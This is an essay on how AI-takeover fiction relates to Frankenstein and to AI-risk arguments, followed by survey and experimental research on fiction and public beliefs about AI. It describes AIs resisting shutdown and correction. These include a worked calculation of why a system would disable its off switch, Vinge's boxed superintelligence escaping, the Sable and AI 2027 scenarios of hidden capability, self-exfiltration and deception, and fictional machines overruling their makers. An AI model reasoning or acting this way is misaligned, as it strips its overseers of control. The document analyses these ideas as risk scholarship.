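In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. They give the order casually, so the Second Law, which makes robots obey, pulls Speedy towards the selenium only weakly. Because he was expensive, his makers strengthened the Third Law, which makes robots protect themselves, and a dangerous gas near the selenium pushes him back harder the closer he gets. He runs in circles at the distance where the two forces balance, while the men run out of time. Speedy bears no one any malice; he is misaligned because two sensible rules each have a slightly unusual strength.

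"Little Lost Robot" is closer to *Frankenstein*. Scientists at a space station work in mild radiation, and ordinary robots keep dragging them out of it for their own safety. So the government secretly has some robots built without the second half of the First Law, which means they may not injure people but may let them come to harm. Calvin sees at once that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone's head, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

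An angry physicist tells one of these robots, Nestor 10, to "go lose yourself", and Nestor hides among 62 ordinary robots that look exactly like him. Calvin tries to expose him by dropping a weight towards a man in a chair and stopping it at the last moment. The ordinary robots have to jump forward to save the man, but Nestor jumps as well, to avoid detection. She then tells the robots that deadly electric cables lie in their way. This time none of them moves, because Nestor has persuaded the others that a robot who dies before reaching the man can't save him. Finally, she tells them that lethal gamma rays will block the way, but uses harmless infrared instead. Only Nestor starts forward, because he is the only one who has learned enough physics at the station to tell the difference, and this gives him away.

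Bogert thinks Nestor is following an order as well as he can. Calvin thinks Nestor resents taking orders from inferior beings, and that only the First Law makes any robot submit to people. Asimov gives support to both views. As Nestor advances on Calvin, he protests that he must stay lost, but also that he is intelligent and that his masters are weak and slow. His makers have suppressed the rebellion found in older stories without removing its cause, and it returns when they weaken one clause of the First Law.

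Humans lose control altogether in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. Four great Machines manage the world's economy, but small things keep going wrong, such as a late canal and lost production at a mine. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that people who oppose the Machines have been disobeying them. Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the errors themselves, to push those opponents out of important jobs. They have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would suffer most if it lost the Machines. Disobeying them doesn't work, because they predict the disobedience and adjust their instructions to allow for it. They won't explain any of this, since the truth might make people unhappy.

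Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. Either way, the safety rules worked, and as a result humanity has rulers it can't remove or even question. Asimov had got rid of the murderous robot, but his plots still depended on people losing control of what they had made.

The Laws also assume that someone knows how to install them. Klass quotes a character in Robert Heinlein's novel *Friday* (1982) who loved the old robot stories but wonders how anyone could make a self-aware, intelligent being loyal to humans. Asimov gave his robots "positronic brains" that engineers could design to obey the Laws. This was enough for fiction, but it left out how the engineers would do it, which is the hardest part of the problem.

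### Rebellion and literal command

Speedy's story follows a plot older than *Frankenstein*. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which follows a tale by the ancient writer Lucian, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but forgets the word that stops it, and the house begins to flood. When he chops the broom in two, both halves fetch water. In a version of the golem legend, a rabbi's wife sends the golem for water, with much the same result. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, later used such tales to warn about automatic machines.

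The two plots differ in whether the harm depends on the created being wanting something for itself. Shelley's creature would have killed nobody without his loneliness and anger, so Victor might have prevented the murders by treating him better. The broom floods the house without wanting anything for itself, so kindness would not have helped. The apprentice needed a more careful instruction and a way to cancel it.

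Barthelmess and Furbach, in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014), tell a version of the golem story in which Rabbi Löw of Prague makes the golem to protect the Jews of the ghetto. He has to deactivate it every Sabbath, forgets once, and it runs wild. They suggest calling the plot that Asimov disliked the golem pattern rather than naming it after Frankenstein, since Shelley's creature becomes violent only because people reject him. That would be more accurate, although it's probably too late to change the name. In 1808, ten years before Shelley published her novel, Jacob Grimm printed another version, in which the maker loses control of the golem and dies. It grows every day until he can no longer reach its forehead to rub out the letter that keeps it alive. He tricks it into bending down and erases the letter, but the clay collapses and crushes him.

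In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding* printed four months after "Little Lost Robot", robots that follow their instructions literally come to control whole planets. An inventor called Sledge, whose discoveries led to a terrible war, builds humanoid robots to stop people from harming one another again. Their central rule is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. To prevent injuries, the robots forbid driving, sport and sharp tools. They do all the work, leaving people nothing to do but sit with folded hands, and they operate on the brain of anyone who is unhappy about it. Sledge tries to destroy the machinery that controls the robots, but they guard it against him and eventually operate on him too.

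Unlike the careless apprentice, Sledge thought hard about his instruction, and most people would have approved of it. He sees the robots as obeying him perfectly, but his neighbours find that they ignore everything anyone tells them. Literal obedience can therefore lead to something very like a rebellion if the machine treats its maker's attempt to change the command as another danger to guard against.

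### Machines with missiles

Williamson's robots needed time to reach every town, but nuclear weapons let writers give a single computer the power to threaten everyone at once.

In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the American president gives a computer control of the country's missiles so that no one can start a war out of panic or anger. Its chief designer, Charles Forbin, has made it impossible to tamper with, to protect it from enemies and saboteurs. Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. The combined machine then takes over the world and promises to end war, which is roughly what its makers wanted, and Forbin's own safeguards prevent him from interfering. In the 1970 film, he remarks that *Frankenstein*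 ought to be required reading for scientists.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) goes further towards extinction but explains less. A soldier from the future, Kyle Reese, says that the American military trusted a network of defence computers to run everything. The network, Skynet, became intelligent, decided that all people, not only the enemy, were a threat, and started a nuclear war. Its machines then hunted the survivors. Reese gives this history in a few sentences, and most of the film follows a robot hunting a woman through Los Angeles. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked when its frightened operators tried to switch it off. This gives Skynet a better reason to fight and makes it a little more like Shelley's creature, whose maker also turns against him as soon as he wakes.

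### What goes back to Shelley

| Story | Who makes the beings | Why they turn | Reach of the harm | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter (1863) | Everyone who improves a machine | They don't; people come to depend on them | Humanity loses its supremacy | Humanity, as well-kept animals |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Two inventors, then a company | Disputed: Gall's changes, numbers, greed, a wish to rule | The human species | Alquist |
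| "I, Robot" (1939) | Dr Link | Adam doesn't, though people expect him to | People persecute Adam | Everyone except Dr Link, who dies by accident |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Sledge | They follow their rule too well | Freedom on many planets | Nearly everyone, with nothing to do |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | A robot company | They extend the First Law to humanity | Control of the world's future | Everyone |
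| *Colossus* (1966) | A government team | It prevents war at any cost | Many deaths, then permanent rule | Most people |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | A military contractor | It judges all people a threat | Most of humanity | A resistance, which eventually wins |

Of these seven stories, only *R.U.R.* ends with humanity almost extinct, though seven are too few for statistics. In the others, people usually live on under masters they can't get rid of, or fight back. One reason may be that surviving characters leave room for a sequel.

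Shelley's clearest contribution is a maker who uses science instead of magic and has to answer for the result. She also gave the created being a voice and a grievance. Radius, Nestor 10 and Adam Link can all explain what they have against people. The fear that created beings will multiply and replace humanity is in *Frankenstein* too, although Butler came to it through Darwin. Only Binder, Asimov and the film of *Colossus* mention *Frankenstein* by name, so the case for its influence on the other stories rests on resemblance.

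*The Last Man* probably had little influence on the extinction in these stories, since it was hard to find when most of them appeared. The mass production, the missiles and the machine that nobody can switch off all come from later industry and war.

The later stories also differ from *Frankenstein* in why the beings are created. Victor hoped for a grateful new species, not a servant, and he gave the creature no work and no orders until he told him to go away. From Čapek onwards, nearly all the created beings exist to work or fight for people, and when they rebel, they do so as slaves or workers would. Calvin explains Nestor's behaviour by saying that all normal life resents domination. Shelley's creature had the opposite complaint, because he wanted to belong to Victor and Victor rejected him.

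## What writers on AI risk took from fiction and what they rejected

The scientists and philosophers who first argued that intelligent machines might take over were fairly open about the stories they used, naming them in lectures, articles and reference lists. Most preferred tales about magic that obeys commands too literally, and they rarely mentioned *Frankenstein*.

### Turing and *Erewhon*

In a Manchester lecture of about 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said he expected machines to outdo people soon after they could learn, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

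Turing took the outcome from Butler without the explanation. Butler's machines improve because people keep the best ones, whereas Turing's can learn without anyone choosing among them. He also left out the Erewhonians' remedy of getting rid of their machinery. In another talk from 1951, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing imagined people controlling the machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought humanity would "feel greatly humbled" even then, so he seems to have worried more about its rank than its survival.

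Turing came closest to Shelley in a 1948 report that listed reasons people had for denying that machines could be intelligent. One was a religious belief that trying to build such machines was "Promethean irreverence". Turing thought this purely emotional and didn't try to refute it. The phrase recalls Shelley's subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, but anyone with a classical education could have come up with it. Either way, Turing was rejecting the moral that Peake's play had attached to *Frankenstein*, that the maker was wrong to presume to make anything.

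### Wiener and literal-minded magic

By 1960, a computer program had learned to beat its own programmer at draughts after ten to twenty hours of play. Many people dismissed Butler's prediction because they believed a machine could only do what its maker had put into it. Norbert Wiener replied in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that the program was original enough to surprise its maker, and that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved.

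Wiener took from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" the idea that a machine may act so fast that its operators don't realize in time that they should switch it off. In the story, the boy survives only because his master comes home. He might have drowned if he had needed to search the master's books for the spell that stops the broom. Wiener's everyday example is a bottle factory with orders to produce as much as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

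Norbert Wiener took a lesson about wishes from "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200, and they receive exactly that sum from the local factory because their son has died in its machinery. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that magic of this kind "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected the same of learning machines. He worried most about nuclear war. A machine couldn't be trained on real nuclear wars, because humanity would be gone before there had been enough of them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning left out the country's survival, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

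The broom and the paw were useful to Wiener because they do harm without malice. He also included a tale that does not fit this pattern, from the *Arabian Nights*, in which a fisherman frees a genie from a jar and the genie announces that he will kill him. The genie had once meant to reward his rescuer, but changed his mind after centuries of waiting. He is resentful rather than literal-minded, and is the nearest thing to Shelley's creature in Wiener's collection, but Wiener took no interest in his grievance.

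Wiener also describes people who long for mechanical servants because machines never answer back, and he connects them with *R.U.R.* He calls the machine the modern counterpart of the golem. He asks whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature and lose, and looks for an answer in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. Shelley's creature reads *Paradise Lost* and compares himself with both Adam and Satan, but Wiener mentions *Frankenstein* in neither work. Like Turing, he refuses to condemn making such machines. He thinks the sin is using them for selfish ends or letting them take the blame for a decision.

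### Good, Vinge and the runaway machine

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, described a machine that improves itself. He proposed building a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, raising it to that of a baby and then that of Newton, teaching the machine how it was made, and asking it to design a better one. He expected science to advance explosively after that, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

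Good cited no fiction, but he imagined an event that soon appeared in it. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines might hold a summit by satellite and decide to merge, which could lead to world government. He liked the idea. Four years later, Jones presented nearly the same event as a catastrophe in *Colossus*.

In 1965 Good gave the argument its best-known form. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). He named no story there, and seems to have taken from the genre only a willingness to consider the subject. He later advised Stanley Kubrick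 on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), whose murderous computer HAL became a standard image of dangerous AI.

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Nine of his thirty references are works of fiction. He suspected that science fiction writers had felt the problem first because it interfered with their work. When they tried to extrapolate technology honestly, they could not imagine what came after a point in the near future. When Vinge quotes Good's passage, he leaves out the sentences about science fiction.

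Vinge used well-known stories mainly as examples of safeguards that would fail. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, humanity has banned machines that imitate the human mind. Vinge argued that such a ban would only ensure that someone else built them first, because automation brings such large advantages. This is too strong, since treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which also bring advantages. He called Asimov's Laws a wonderful dream, but thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He also doubted that anyone could lock up a superior mind. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have a year to plan for every half minute of theirs, and would eventually find some helpful advice for them that also allowed the prisoner to escape.

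### Sparrows and King Midas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable of his own. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide life would be easier with an owl to help them. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn to tame an owl. The flock's elder answers that finding an owl egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait, and most of the birds fly off to look for one. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, which is difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

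Bostrom's fable is about doing things in the right order. The sparrows don't make the owl, and it has no grievance against them. They plan to raise it from the egg, so they have accepted the duty that Latour and Hunt say Victor neglected, but the owl may still eat them. The fable works only because readers already know that owls eat small birds. Bostrom argues separately, in later chapters, that an AI system would be dangerous to its makers.

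Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, prefers the story of King Midas. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), he describes a robot that brilliantly pursues the wrong objective and destroys mankind. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he credits Wiener's 1960 article with the warning and remarks that in every story about three wishes, the last wish undoes the first two. In his version of the myth, as AI and Faith retells it, Midas turns his food and family to gold and starves. In Ovid's version, a god lets Midas wash the gift off in a river. The grimmer ending suits Russell's argument better, because people who had lost control of a machine would have no one to reverse their mistake.

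Russell also proposes a remedy, which the wishing stories rarely do. He wants machines to treat a request as evidence of what someone wants, and to remain unsure what else that person wants. A robot built this way would have asked Midas whether he meant his wish to include his relatives. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) observed that Russell mentions the stranger scenarios without dwelling on them, and explains his ideas through a household robot called Robbie and its owner, Harriet. Robbie is also the name of the gentle nursemaid in the first story of Asimov's *I, Robot*. Russell may have borrowed the name from Asimov, who disliked stories about murderous robots.

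### The argument without the stories

The modern case for worrying about AI does not depend on any of these tales. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are much better than people at planning, science and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from what people want, because developers shape a system's goals indirectly and can't reliably check the result.
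3. Whatever its goal, such a system will usually achieve more if it keeps running, gains resources and stops people from changing the goal.
4. People will try to correct it or switch it off, and a capable enough system will prevent them.
5. Humanity will then die out or permanently lose control of its future, because the system uses what people need or removes them as an obstacle.

The tendency in step 3 is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom named it in 2012. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to another goal, and the claim is that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same instrumental goals. For example, a system that catalogues beetles and one that raises a company's sales both need electricity and computers, and neither can finish its job if someone switches it off.

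Suppose the beetle system values its finished catalogue at 100, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch is then worth 5. If the effort required subtracts only 1 from that, the system has a reason to disable the switch, even though it values nothing except beetles and has no fear of death. The same calculation applies to the sales system.

Russell and his colleagues tried to change this calculation. Conn describes a game in which a robot can either go ahead with a plan or announce it first, which gives its owner a chance to switch it off. Suppose, for illustration, the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan would benefit its owner by 10 and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10. If it goes ahead, it expects an average benefit of 2. If it announces the plan and she stops it whenever it would harm her, it expects 6, so it has a good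 reason to leave the switch alone. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and if its owner might stop it by mistake, it would do better to disable the switch. The solution therefore works only for a robot that already aims at its owner's good and believes she knows more about that than it does, and building such a robot is still most of the problem.

The argument for instrumental convergence is strongest for systems that have ambitious, long-term goals and that people could do little to stop. A resource can be useful without being worth seizing, and a beetle system might find it cheaper to buy electricity than to take over the power grid. A system that cares only about finishing a task in the next hour has little reason to seize much of anything. These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because companies want AI that can carry out long projects by itself.

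In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program learns to improve itself, gathers resources, protects itself, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) credits the novel, which predates the theorists' work, with an early version of instrumental convergence. Omohundro, however, argued from the economic theory of rational choice and could have reached the same conclusion without reading Ryan.

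### How the argument differs from *Frankenstein*

| | The argument about AI | *Frankenstein* |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Many companies in competition | One student, in secret |
| Ability | Enough to defeat humanity | A very strong body and a gifted human mind |
| Source of the conflict | A goal that leaves out something people need | Disputed, but mainly rejection and revenge |
| Suffering | Unnecessary | The creature's main complaint |
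| What the being seeks | Resources, survival and freedom from correction | Sympathy, then a companion, then revenge |
| Loss of control | The system stops people from switching it off | Victor runs away without trying to control the creature |
| Reach of the harm | Humanity | Victor, his family and friends |

The creature is a poor example of instrumental convergence. He can live on acorns, offers to leave for the wilderness, and plans to burn himself once Victor is dead. During the chase, he leaves food for Victor because his revenge requires Victor to be alive and miserable. The beetle system would have no reason to torment its makers, or to stop pursuing its goal when they died.

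Frankenstein's creature is easier to deal with in one respect, because he wants something that only Victor can give him, so the two can bargain. A weak AI system might also bargain, but one that could run its own power stations and factories would need nothing from people. Victor's reasoning in Orkney is the part of the novel closest to the modern argument, because the danger he sees there does not depend on the creatures being unhappy.

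### The Terminator in every article

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI and other large-scale risks, has long complained about film imagery. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalled that in the early days all press coverage of the institute's AI work brought in Terminator. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she objects that people picture a scheming machine, whereas real AI systems have no malevolence.

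She is right about the pictures, but the plot of *The Terminator* is less misleading than its robots. A writer on AI risk could illustrate instrumental convergence with the sequel's account of Skynet fighting back when its operators try to switch it off. The gun-carrying metal skeletons mislead people by suggesting that a dangerous AI needs a body and that people could fight it in an ordinary war and win.

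Films have also given these writers an audience. In April 2014, National Public Radio asked Russell for an interview about *Transcendence*, in which a dying AI professor from Berkeley, Russell's own university, has his mind copied into a supercomputer and threatens to take over the world. Russell went to see the film, then reviewed it with three physicists, including Stephen Hawking. From then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity. By his account he had already reached that view in 2013, and the film gave him an occasion to publish it.

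The institute objected to only one kind of story, and it has since sponsored others. It ran a competition for teams to imagine worlds with friendly AI, and helped run a contest for television scripts. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and a rare murder shakes the residents. Javorsky argues that people can't steer towards a good future they have never imagined. This is reasonable, but people who enter a competition for hopeful futures will describe them whether or not they are likely.

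### Scenarios written to persuade

Some writers on AI risk who criticise science fiction have written work that looks much like it. Doing so needs some defence, since Yudkowsky has warned against treating fictional events as evidence and Bostrom has warned against good-story bias.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story about AI causing human extinction. A company called Galvanic trains a system called Sable and has it work on hard mathematical problems. Sable works out that it could do more without supervision, hides this, and gets copies of itself out of the company. It later spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer, and people give it more computing power and robots to cope with the disaster, until it no longer needs humans.

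Yudkowsky and Soares present the story of Sable as one of many possible routes to human extinction. They say they can predict the outcome but not the route, much as a beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. They include the story because readers who follow the abstract argument still want to know how a program without hands could kill anyone.

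Scott Alexander, who accepts much of the case for worrying about AI, thought the scenario sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. The editor Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the scenario relies on a sudden leap in ability that the book does not properly defend. Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's institute, replied that the argument does not need a sudden leap, and that slower progress could end in the same place. This is a fair defence of the argument, but if the plot could be quite different without affecting the conclusion, a reader who finds this plot convincing has not learned much about whether the conclusion is true.

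Alexander had also helped write *AI 2027* (2025), with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three others. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. When the staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The reader can choose between two endings. In one, the committee slows down, and humanity survives with a few people holding enormous power. In the other, the committee keeps using the system, and the American and Chinese systems agree to build a joint successor, as in Good's article and *Colossus*. AI then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

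Shelley also used disease to end humanity in *The Last Man*, though nothing suggests that Kokotajlo and his colleagues took the idea from her. Her narrator, Verney, survives, but in their scenario drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines, and an anonymous narrator with no particular vantage point reports the events. The extinction is more complete than Shelley's, and rather less moving because nobody like Verney remains.

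Kokotajlo's group wanted a forecast concrete enough that other people could find mistakes in it. Writing out each stage made them face questions they could have skipped in a general prediction. They had also run exercises in which people played the parts of companies and governments, and they offered prizes for corrections and rival scenarios.

Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it fiction rather than science. A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, showed that the statistical model behind the dates was badly constructed. Kokotajlo's group corrected some of the errors and paid titotal a reward, but said their forecast also rested on judgement and other evidence.

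Each vivid detail also makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to be exactly right. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the whole story has only about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo's group could reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that many other stories lead to a similar ending. But *AI 2027* has an advantage over the story of Sable because it attaches dates and numbers to its events. Readers can check those against what happens, which they can't do with most novels.

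### How often Shelley appears

Muehlhauser, who in 2012 ran the institute that Soares runs now, compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI risk up to 1993. He credits Butler, Čapek, Williamson, Jones and Ryan, and about a third of his 35 references are works of fiction, but neither of Shelley's novels is among them. Vinge doesn't list her either, and Good's 1962 article and Wiener's two works leave her out. The timeline records who stated an idea first, not who read whom, so the novelists on it may have had less influence than their inclusion suggests. Still, Muehlhauser cites so much fiction that he could easily have included *Frankenstein*.

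Galvanic, the name of Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional company, may be a joking reference to Mary Shelley. Her 1831 introduction to *Frankenstein* mentions galvanism, the use of electricity to make dead muscles move, as a hint that someone might one day reanimate a corpse. Or the authors may have chosen the name simply because it suits a technology company.

These writers most likely left Mary Shelley out because they wanted a danger that did not depend on malice or mistreatment, and they could find one in the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice, the monkey's paw and King Midas. If they had used *Frankenstein*, critics could have replied that people need only be kind to their machines. Asimov had also made the name "Frankenstein" a label for irrational fear, so anyone who wanted engineers to listen had a reason to avoid it. The novel may still have influenced these writers, since they all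 grew up in a culture full of Frankenstein films and jokes and people seldom cite something so familiar.

Good did not mention Shelley when he advised taking science fiction seriously, but later readers sometimes add her. The blogger at flyingpenguin quotes his advice and immediately adds that Mary Wollstonecraft's daughter invented the genre with *Frankenstein*.

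## Surveys and experiments on fiction and public beliefs about AI

Turing, Wiener and Vinge named the stories they had in mind, but most people leave no such record. Researchers studying whether fiction affects what the public thinks about AI have mainly compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. Occasionally they have shown people a story and measured any change in their views. Nearly all of this work is about films and television.

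### How a story might change a belief

In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on the screen, an effect he called cultivation. A heavy viewer of crime dramas might overestimate how common murder is, although no single episode taught them that. If cultivation shapes beliefs about AI, people who regularly watch science fiction should hold different beliefs about it from people who don't, and watching one film should have little effect.

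The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that people absorbed in a story, a state known as narrative transportation, dispute it less, so their beliefs move towards it. A single novel could have this effect, which should be strongest in the most absorbed readers. But people who already find a story plausible may also become absorbed in it more easily, so a link between absorption and belief doesn't show which came first.

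The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave suggested that fiction supplies "synthetic experiences", which people later use much as they use memories of real events. A 62-year-old woman in Florida reasoned this way in Slingshot Strategies' 2026 poll, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*. She opposed using AI in war because in Hollywood films about it, "it never ends well". This is a clear example of fictional evidence, since she treated endings chosen by screenwriters as a record of how such wars turn out. She may have distrusted military AI anyway and found the films a convenient way to say so.

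Fiction can change some political attitudes. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris reported three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in the government, although one might have expected them to. So a frightening film about AI may not make people afraid of AI.

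### The "killer robots" experiment

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to scare the public. Ed Finn, who reviewed Hunt's book on *Frankenstein*, wrote in *The New York Times* that he worried stories about rogue machines were a dangerous way to think about AI.

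Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the term "killer robots" and reminders of science fiction films affect opinion on autonomous weapons. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarised it on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, using the term "killer robots" in only some versions of the question. Before giving their opinion, some respondents went through a list of science fiction films and said which they had seen, which was meant to put the films in their minds. The others answered the film questions afterwards.

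Neither change made a significant difference across the whole sample. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that people were no more likely to support a ban when the question used the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

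People who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered questions about the films first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, though they don't give its size in their summary. They conclude that fiction influences a small group of fans but doesn't change most people's opinions.

Young and Carpenter's experiment is the closest thing to a causal test of whether stories about dangerous machines affect what the public thinks of AI. They randomly assigned the label and the order of the questions, but they could not randomly assign which films people had seen over their lifetimes. The extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first is good evidence that a reminder can affect fans. The difference between fans and other people is weaker evidence that the films influence opinion, because people who like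 science fiction may already think more about technology and its dangers.

Their null result also has limits. With about 500 people in each half of the sample and opinion evenly divided, a difference of less than about six percentage points would not normally count as significant. More importantly, almost every American adult has come across the Terminator in some form, so some of the people who read only about "autonomous weapons" probably pictured it anyway. Both groups may therefore have had killer robots in mind. The experiment shows that one more mention makes little difference, but it did not test the cumulative effect of forty years of mentions.

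### Watching a whole film

A better test of fiction is to randomly assign the story itself, as Appel, Krause and colleagues did in *Meaning Through Fiction*. Their 56 participants came from introductory social science classes; 41 were women, and the average age was 21. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his household robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same summer about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Everyone answered questions straight afterwards and again two weeks later.

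The people who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot was. Those with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The results held after two weeks.

Appel and colleagues can be fairly confident about the first step because they randomly assigned participants to films. The later steps are correlations, since they could not randomly assign how connected someone felt to a robot. The sample was also small, and the film is about a likeable robot that helps with burglaries. The results therefore don't establish that a film about a murderous robot would make people less willing to buy a robot, let alone by the same amount.

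In a 2015 experiment by Mara and Appel, described by Appel and colleagues, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a non-fiction leaflet about it, apparently because the story made the robot seem more human. Other researchers have found that people use information from stories, including wrong information, to answer factual questions about the real world. They did this less when the story had a fantastic setting than when it had a familiar one. Readers apparently keep some distance from fantastic stories, which is a reason to expect science fiction to be less persuasive than realistic fiction.

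### People who watch more science fiction

Surveys have much larger samples than these experiments and can detect the slow effects that cultivation theory predicts, but they can't easily separate the effect of watching science fiction from the reasons people watch it.

In a nationally representative survey of 1,541 Americans published in 2017, about 26% reported heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. Exposure to science fiction was one predictor of this fear. That is consistent with cultivation, but the same correlation would appear if people who already find robots fascinating and alarming watch more films about them.

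Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with part of this problem by questioning the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Each time they asked whether people supported developing AI, funding research on it, and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive). They then tested whether viewing habits in March predicted how people's scores changed by the autumn.

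Following technology news predicted a change in support, but watching science fiction by itself did not. People who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than people who rarely did, after adjusting for their initial support and for differences such as education and age. The news at the time described AI's benefits more often than its dangers, so this result would be expected if people's views reflect the balance of what they read.

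Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. The coefficients that Brewer and colleagues report give the following gaps in later support between people who watched science fiction nearly every day and people who seldom watched it:

| | Seldom talked about new technology | Talked about it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom followed technology news | +0.06 | −0.75 |
| Followed it nearly every day | +0.60 | −0.21 |

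Frequent science fiction viewers became more supportive of AI if they followed the news but seldom discussed it, and much less supportive if they discussed technology but ignored the news. Perhaps news coverage makes helpful robots seem more realistic than villainous ones, while friends who have just seen a film are more likely to talk about the villain. But both groups are at the extremes of the sample and contain few people. Adding all three combinations to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes.

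Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of artificial intelligence. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people, or just under 2%, mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 13% described AI as dangerous or out of control, and 56 people, about 3%, specifically mentioned the end of the world or a takeover. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. Mentioning science fiction was also unrelated to whether someone supported AI.

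Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 where they got their information about AI and what they thought it could do. About 19% thought it could take over the world. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than others. This evidence is limited because people may not know where their ideas came from, and most named more than one source.

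Nader and colleagues did find a link between thinking that films and games portray AI realistically and believing that AI could take over the world. About 24% of people who found the portrayals realistic held that belief, compared with about 19% of those who disagreed. The researchers report the link as statistically significant, but the difference between those two groups alone would not be, so the result probably depends on the many people who neither agreed nor disagreed. People who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future and far more open to an emotional relationship with an AI, so they seem to have believed in friendly machines as readily as hostile ones.

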